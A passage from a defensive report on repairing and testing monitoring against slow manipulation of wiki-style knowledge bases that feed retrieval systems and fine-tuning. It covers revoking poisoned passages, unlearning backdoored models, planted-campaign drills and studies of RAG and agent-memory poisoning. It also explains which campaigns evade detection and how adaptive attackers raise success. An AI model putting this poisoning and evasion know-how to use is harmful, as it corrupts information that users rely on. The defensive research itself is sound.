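Staff can safely revert a single edit if no later edit depends on it, but this is rarely true on the heater page. If they restored only the figure that April's edit removed, the page would attribute it to a trade magazine that does not contain it. They would also have to restore the laboratory report by undoing part of March's edit.

Rebuilding works better for a long campaign:

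1. Start from the last version that someone has checked against outside sources.
2. Set aside the campaign's edits.
3. Reapply all other edits in order.
4. Have a person examine every edit that touches text the campaign changed.

The last step matters because honest editors build on the manipulated text. Suppose a volunteer with no part in the campaign had read the December page and added to its introduction that the Veskar 40 is safe with a window open. That sentence should be removed because it depends on the laboratory advice being missing. If another volunteer had added a new accident report, the report should stay, even though the sentence around it has to change.

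Restoring the January page would also remove some improvements. The advice to open a window is true and useful, the maker did recall the heaters voluntarily, and the claim about two deaths did need a better source than a local newspaper. The repaired page could keep these improvements alongside the laboratory's measurement and its advice against indoor use. Judging each claim takes longer than restoring an old version, but without that work the restored text would be as unexamined as the text it replaced.

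Staff should explain the repair where future editors will see it, with a link to the saved laboratory report. Otherwise an honest editor may find the dead link and remove the figure again.

### Removing what came from a bad change

By the time staff repair the page, a retrieval system may have copied its old text into many passages and summaries. The design by Xu and colleagues finds these through their lineage, storing with each vector the identifiers of its document, source, version, import batch, passage and the model that produced it. When staff revoke a document, the system leaves everything derived from it out of searches without rebuilding the store.

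Staff have to decide how much to revoke. In a test with planted items, all three options removed every planted item but differed greatly in how many clean items they also removed.

| Scope | When it is appropriate | Clean items also removed |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Staff know exactly which items are bad, and the lineage is reliable | 0% |
| Batch | One import is suspect | About 43% |
| Source | A publisher or a login is compromised | About 83% |

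The result for single items depends on knowing which ones to remove, which is usually the hard part of responding to a slow campaign. Any changes that staff haven't identified stay in place. Xu and colleagues recommend the narrowest scope that the evidence supports.

When a wiki account has a long history, reviewing its edits is often better than undoing them all. If an account made 400 edits and 40 of them were slanted, undoing all 400 would also remove 360 good ones. Reading all 400 at five minutes each would take about 33 hours. Staff could start with the edits that removed warnings, measurements or independent sources.

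The scope can be as broad as a whole topic. In March 2025 the ADL urged search engines and AI developers to give less weight to all Wikipedia content on Jews, Israel and the Middle East conflict. Tech for Palestine objected that American news articles, which it considers biased towards Israel, would take Wikipedia's place. Whether or not either claim is right, removing a source always gives more influence to those that remain.

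Revocation also doesn't restore deleted text. If staff hid every passage from the December heater page, the retrieval system might answer from the maker's manual alone. Staff should add the repaired page at the same moment they hide the old one.

Hidden passages can also crowd out good ones. If a search fetches five passages and then discards the hidden ones, the model may receive only two or three. In another test, Xu and colleagues hid 30% of a store. Without fetching extra passages, the system returned about 70% of the passages it should have when the hidden ones were scattered at random, but only 38% when they were concentrated on the test questions. Fetching four times as many passages solved the problem in both cases. After a campaign, the hidden passages will probably be concentrated on one topic, so a system should fetch extra passages before filtering out the hidden ones.

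### Caches, backups and other copies

A hidden passage may stay in the index until the database clears it out, and in backups long after that. If a server fails in March and staff restore a backup from December, the old heater page could return to the search results. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a marker for each revoked item and applying the markers whenever someone restores or rebuilds the store. The markers have to last as long as any copy of the item. The researchers did not test a restore, so an organisation should test one before it has to rely on the process.

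Even an intact store may keep returning hidden items for a short time. Xu and colleagues found that 29% to 48% of searches immediately after the change still returned revoked items when they relied on a filter inside one version of the database, but none did when they checked each result against a separate list of permitted items. A brief delay hardly matters after a campaign that lasted a year, but staff should repeat the affected questions to confirm the removal worked.

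Other copies need different treatment:

- **Saved answers.** Many systems store answers to common questions to save time. Staff should delete every saved answer that used a revoked passage.
- **Summaries and translations.** Staff should produce these again from the repaired page, or have someone check them against it.
- **Copies on other websites.** The organisation can notify the owners but usually cannot make them change anything.
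- **The change log.** The bad text should stay here, out of reach of searches, because later investigators may need it.

### Retraining or unlearning a model

If the bad text has entered a fine-tuning stream, the organisation also has to repair its models. Retraining starts from a model saved before the first poisoned example and uses the cleaned data. The organisation has to discard every later version, along with any training examples those versions generated.

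Unlearning changes the poisoned model directly. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's error on each example, while a common form of unlearning, gradient ascent, increases the error on the poisoned ones:

θ ← θ + η∇L,

where θ stands for the parameters, L is the error on the poisoned examples, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. Ordinary training has a minus sign in place of the plus.

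Thota and Nilizadeh used this method on poisoned summarisation models. It restored 85.3% of the original behaviour on average and took a sixth to a quarter of the computing needed for full retraining. The poisoning had also made the models copy more sentences from the documents instead of rephrasing them, and unlearning reversed 94% to 96% of that change. Overall recovery fell to 78% to 82% when the attacker adapted to the defence.

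So if retraining costs $12,000, unlearning might cost $2,000 to $3,000 and leave roughly a seventh of the damage. That could be worth it for a tool that summarises news. For one that answers questions about carbon monoxide, unlearning is better used as a temporary measure until the organisation can retrain the model.

Both methods depend on finding the poison. If staff find 90% of 250 poisoned examples, 25 remain. Retraining without the other 225 would probably remove a hidden trigger like the one in GPT-3.5 Turbo, because planting that one took 50 to 90 examples. A general slant towards the maker would shrink, but some of it would probably survive.

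Unlearning is also a poor fit for campaigns that use true statements. The poisoned summaries in these experiments had faults, such as toxic language, that a model should stop producing. But if the poisoned examples say that users should open a window, gradient ascent would teach the model to avoid correct advice. It is better to add the facts the examples left out, such as the laboratory's measurement, and retrain on the balanced set.

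### How long known errors last

An error can remain in a knowledge base long after someone finds it. Haohan Shi and colleagues at Northwestern University studied 1,181 Wikipedia citations to retracted scientific papers. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* reports that editors had added just over half of them before the retraction, and that the median time to correct those citations was 3.68 years. Editors had added another fifth after the retraction without warning readers. Just over a quarter of the citations noted the retraction.

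The delay was longest in the fields where errors are most likely to affect someone's health. The median was 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 days (about five years) in the health sciences and 2,720 days (more than seven years) in the life sciences.

Laura Kurek, a researcher at the University of Michigan, noted that less than 0.1% of the 1.6 million scientific papers cited on Wikipedia are retracted, and said the site "eventually gets it right". Shi replied that the share is low only because retractions are rare. Both points are fair, but the delay in correcting an affected page matters more to its readers than the overall share of retracted citations.

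Retracted papers should in some ways be easier to deal with than a manipulation campaign, because a public database lists them and few people have a reason to defend them. No such list exists for a campaign's text, and its authors may try to restore it. However, a confirmed campaign attracts attention that an obscure citation does not, and 4hgoat's rewrite lasted weeks, not years.

Shi recommends wider use of automated tools such as RetractionBot, which compares Wikipedia's citations with the database and flags any to retracted papers. An organisation could run a similar check on its own corpus every night, using a list of the sources and claims that its investigators have rejected. It should also give each flagged page an owner and a deadline, because flagging a page does not change its text.

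## Testing the monitoring with planted changes

An organisation that has repaired the damage from one campaign does not know how many others it missed. It can test its monitoring by planting campaigns of its own. It knows how many it planted and when each began, so it can count how many the monitoring finds.

### A drill on a private copy

The safest place for planted campaigns is a private copy of the corpus. Staff start from an old snapshot, replay the recorded changes in their original order and mix the planted ones in:

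1. Disconnect the copy from live search, exports and fine-tuning, and check that nothing gets out.
2. Have someone outside the monitoring team write the campaigns. They should distort dull subjects, such as how long a printer cartridge lasts, so that a leak would hurt nobody. The writer keeps a sealed list of every planted change.
3. Spread the changes at several rates and over different numbers of accounts.
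4. Run the whole process, including human review. Reviewers know that it is a drill but not which changes to look for.
5. Record when each campaign began, when the alarm came, when reviewers confirmed it and when searches stopped returning the text, along with false alarms and reviewer hours.

A drill that planted only false numbers, which are the easiest changes to write, would mainly test fact-checking. Some campaigns should only delete text, soften it or replace a source, as on the heater page. Before the drill, an independent reviewer should see each planted change by itself, and the writer should replace any the reviewer rejects. Otherwise, the drill may measure how well the organisation catches clumsy edits.

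Here are invented results from a drill covering 24 weeks of a corpus with 5,000 topics. Each of the first four rows represents 20 campaigns of 24 changes. Damage is the number of planted changes made by the time reviewers confirmed the campaign.

| Planted changes | Accounts per campaign | Alarms | Confirmed | Median delay | Median damage | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 a week | 1 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 2 weeks | 12 | 40 |
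| 6 a week | 6 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 3 weeks | 18 | 55 |
| 1 a week | 1 | 17 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 15 weeks | 15 | 75 |
| 1 a week | 6 | 11 of 20 | 5 of 20 | Over 24 weeks | 24 | 60 |
| None | – | 120 of 4,920 | 6 of 4,920 | – | – | 130 |

The detection rate was 69% overall but ranged from 25% to 100%. Of the 22 slow campaigns that went undetected, 12 never set off an alarm, and reviewers dismissed the alarms for the other 10. Better investigation of alarms could therefore help nearly as much as better detectors.

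The median delay has to include the campaigns that nobody caught. If staff calculated it from only the five caught campaigns in the fourth row, it might be ten weeks, and the hardest campaigns would seem easier to catch than those in the row above. Staff should also recheck the six confirmed alarms on topics without planted changes, since the recorded history may contain a real campaign.

More than a third of the alarms in this drill are real, compared with about 8% in the earlier example of ordinary monitoring, so reviewers have more reason than usual to take each one seriously. Planting a few campaigns at a time over several drills would be more realistic. A replay also leaves out the reactions of honest editors, such as a volunteer who would have noticed a missing figure and restored it. Some recorded edits will no longer fit the sentences the campaign changed.

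### How many campaigns to plant

If the monitoring catches each campaign with probability p, it catches all of n campaigns with probability pⁿ. The 95% lower bound on the detection rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 campaigns, p is 0.861, so the perfect score in the first row supports only a claim of "at least about 86%". To support a claim of at least 95%, the monitoring must catch 59 out of 59 campaigns, or 92 out of 93 if it misses one. A score of 17 out of 20 gives a lower bound of only 66%.

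Each kind of campaign needs its own sample. Planting 59 of each of the four kinds would make 236 campaigns and take about 680 reviewer hours at the rates in the table. Few organisations will commit that much time. An organisation with fewer hours would do best to plant slow campaigns that use several accounts, because the monitoring is most likely to miss those.

The formula also assumes the campaigns are independent. If one person writes all 20 and uses the same trick each time, the drill is closer to a single test repeated 20 times.

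### False claims and hoaxes on Wikipedia

In November and December 2007, the philosopher P. D. Magnus ran a small experiment on the live Wikipedia to see how often editors quickly correct minor errors (*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*, 2008). He added false claims to pages about philosophers and their works, such as that Wittgenstein had paid fines for using strychnine on squirrels, or that Kant's friends had passed around manuscripts of his poetry. He counted how many were corrected within 48 hours.

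The raw data, which Magnus published as *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, cover 35 pages. Editors reverted the first false claim on 14 of them, flagged it on three and left it alone on 18. The claim about squirrels lasted less than three hours, and the one about Kant's poetry was still there when the experiment ended. *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008) gives a median response time of 2 hours 15 minutes, but this covers only the claims that editors acted on. For all 35 pages, the median would be more than 48 hours.

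Magnus tried to keep his edits from being linked to each other, but some editors linked them anyway. Two editors each undid three of his claims in a row, so 6 of the 14 reverts came from two discoveries. In an earlier test by Alexander Halavais, volunteers removed every false claim within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006). One possible reason for the difference is that an editor who finds one bad edit can look up the account's other edits. Both results support linking changes by author, but neither test lasted long enough to show much about slow manipulation.

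Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, could track the survival of hoaxes over years because they planted none themselves. They collected 21,218 articles that Wikipedia editors had flagged as hoaxes and later deleted, and measured the time from an editor's first check of each new article to the flag.

| Time since the first check | Share of hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
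| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | 99% |

A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. Most survivors had few readers, but 24 hoaxes drew more than 10,000 views each.

These figures are probably too optimistic for slow manipulation. The hoaxes Kumar and colleagues studied were whole articles, and editors routinely check new articles. The study left out false facts in genuine articles because Wikipedia has no way to tag them, and it includes only hoaxes that editors found. On the Chinese Wikipedia, one editor's hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went unnoticed for over a decade, according to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026).

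The hoax study also tested people by showing them a hoax next to a genuine article, without letting them look anything up. They identified the hoax 66% of the time, while a program was right on 86% of the same pairs. People tended to trust well-formatted articles. The program also used the creator's past edits and the number of other articles that mentioned the subject. A drill should therefore give reviewers the information they would have in normal work, or it will underestimate their accuracy.

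Wikipedia has gained defences such as ClueBot NG since 2007. But *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023), which repeats his earlier experiment, reports "surprisingly similar results". Magnus calls the original method crude, and the study is too small to detect a modest improvement. Still, the result suggests that progress against obvious vandalism has done little to help catch small, plausible errors.

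### Why tests on a public resource are objectionable

In its guideline *Do not create hoaxes*, Wikipedia asks people not to test the site in this way and warns that it may block those who do. Readers who rely on a false statement can lose marks at school or, if the topic is medical, harm their health, and volunteers have to spend time cleaning up. Even if a tester removes the claim after two days, it remains in any snapshot taken in the meantime.

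In the best-known case, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names in August 2020 to send flawed changes, or patches, to the developers of the Linux kernel to see whether reviewers would notice. The university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four patches, one of them valid, and says that none got past review. Kees Cook, a member of that board, quotes a timeline that lists five postings (Cook, 2021, *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*).

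In April 2021 a senior Linux developer banned the whole university from contributing. The board then had to check 435 earlier contributions, of which 349 were correct and 39 needed fixing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. One developer's message also cast suspicion on honest work by describing the university's patches in general as bad faith, and Cook conceded that it should have distinguished deliberate flaws from valid fixes.

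Despite all this work, the experiment could not have shown much, because even if reviewers had caught all three flawed patches by themselves, the lower bound on their detection rate would have been only 37%.

Some people thought the outrage was excessive. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) pointed out that a real attacker would not have published a paper afterwards, and that employers send staff fake phishing emails without asking each of them. Another replied that someone senior approves those emails and that employees accept the terms by using the company's systems. That distinction seems right. A company can authorise a drill on its own copy and tell its reviewers that drills take place, but nobody outside a volunteer project can give permission on the volunteers' behalf. The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* now require developers to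 opt in to research on their behaviour, and state that their willingness to receive good-faith patches does not cover deliberately flawed ones.

Wikipedia's guideline suggests a harmless alternative: finding errors already on the site and checking how long they have been there. Researchers would have plenty of errors to study. *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2025), a summary of one study, reports that about 3.3% of the English edition's facts are inconsistent and that language models can help find them. This method measures how long errors last, whatever caused them. It would not find a page like the December version of the heater page, because every sentence there is true.

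Researchers can also show planted text to reviewers privately. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), three volunteers with Wikipedia experience judged 150 planted passages. They thought 78% of the passages from the paper's own attack would survive a first review, compared with 34% of those from PoisonedRAG. The volunteers saw isolated passages without an edit history, so the study measures how plausible the text looked, not how long it would have lasted.

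### Testers who think like defenders

The people who write a drill usually know how the organisation detects manipulation, and they tend to plant the kinds of changes they would look for. A team that worries about sources will plant changes that replace sources. Its detectors will do well in the drill but may miss a campaign that moves criticism down the page, as Portland's alleged contractor did. Hiring outsiders helps, although security consultants may share many of the team's assumptions.

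Real manipulators also learn from what happens to their edits, while a planted campaign usually follows a fixed schedule. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on AI agents that keep notes from one task to the next. When a language model repeatedly revised the planted instruction based on earlier attempts, the attack's success rose by between about 2% and 31%, depending on the memory system. An organisation can imitate this by telling the testers which changes survived and letting them adjust, within a fixed limit on the number of changes and accounts.

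Replaying a known campaign under new account names, such as 4hgoat's 163 edits, tests the monitoring against tactics that the testers didn't devise. But reviewers may remember the campaign, and known campaigns are mostly the careless ones. A failed drill is therefore more informative than a successful one. If the monitoring misses simple campaigns that its own staff wrote, it will almost certainly miss better ones. A high score may only mean that the testers didn't think of campaigns that are harder to detect.

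### What a public benchmark would need

A shared benchmark would let organisations compare their monitoring on campaigns they did not write. For slow manipulation, it would need at least:

- a corpus with months or years of dated changes, including honest shifts such as product recalls
- campaigns made of changes that independent reviewers accepted one at a time, with deletions and source changes among them
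- several rates and numbers of accounts, with realistic but invented account data to protect privacy
- saved copies of the outside sources as they stood on each date
- hidden test campaigns that new writers replace regularly, so that developers cannot tune their detectors to them
- scores for delay, damage, false alarms and reviewer time, not just accuracy

There appears to be no benchmark for detecting slow, low-rate manipulation of a continuously updated knowledge base. Most published poisoning tests use a corpus that does not change. For example, *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) adds one to five planted documents per targeted question to a fixed collection. Xu and colleagues note that tests of defences also rely on static collections or ones built in batches, and their own continuous test lasted only seconds.

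A few tests do cover changes over time. *RADAR* (2026) describes a defence for retrieval systems whose evidence changes from one step to the next. Under the hardest attack, the defence answered 63.6% of questions correctly, against 61.3% for an older defence that the researchers had adapted to changing evidence. Yang and colleagues follow agents through as many as 60 tasks and record whether the original planted note causes later harm or the agent has made new copies of it. A benchmark for knowledge corpora could use the same distinction. But Yang and colleagues plant the instruction only once, so they measure how long one bad item lasts, not the combined effect of many small ones.

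The wiki tasks in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) come closer in subject. In one, an AI agent has to recognise that three accounts are working together on an article about a disaster. In another, the agent should leave an accurate, well-sourced edit in place after an automatic program has flagged it. However, the three accounts edit within a short period, and the agent starts with a case to investigate, whereas in a slow campaign someone first has to notice that there is a case.
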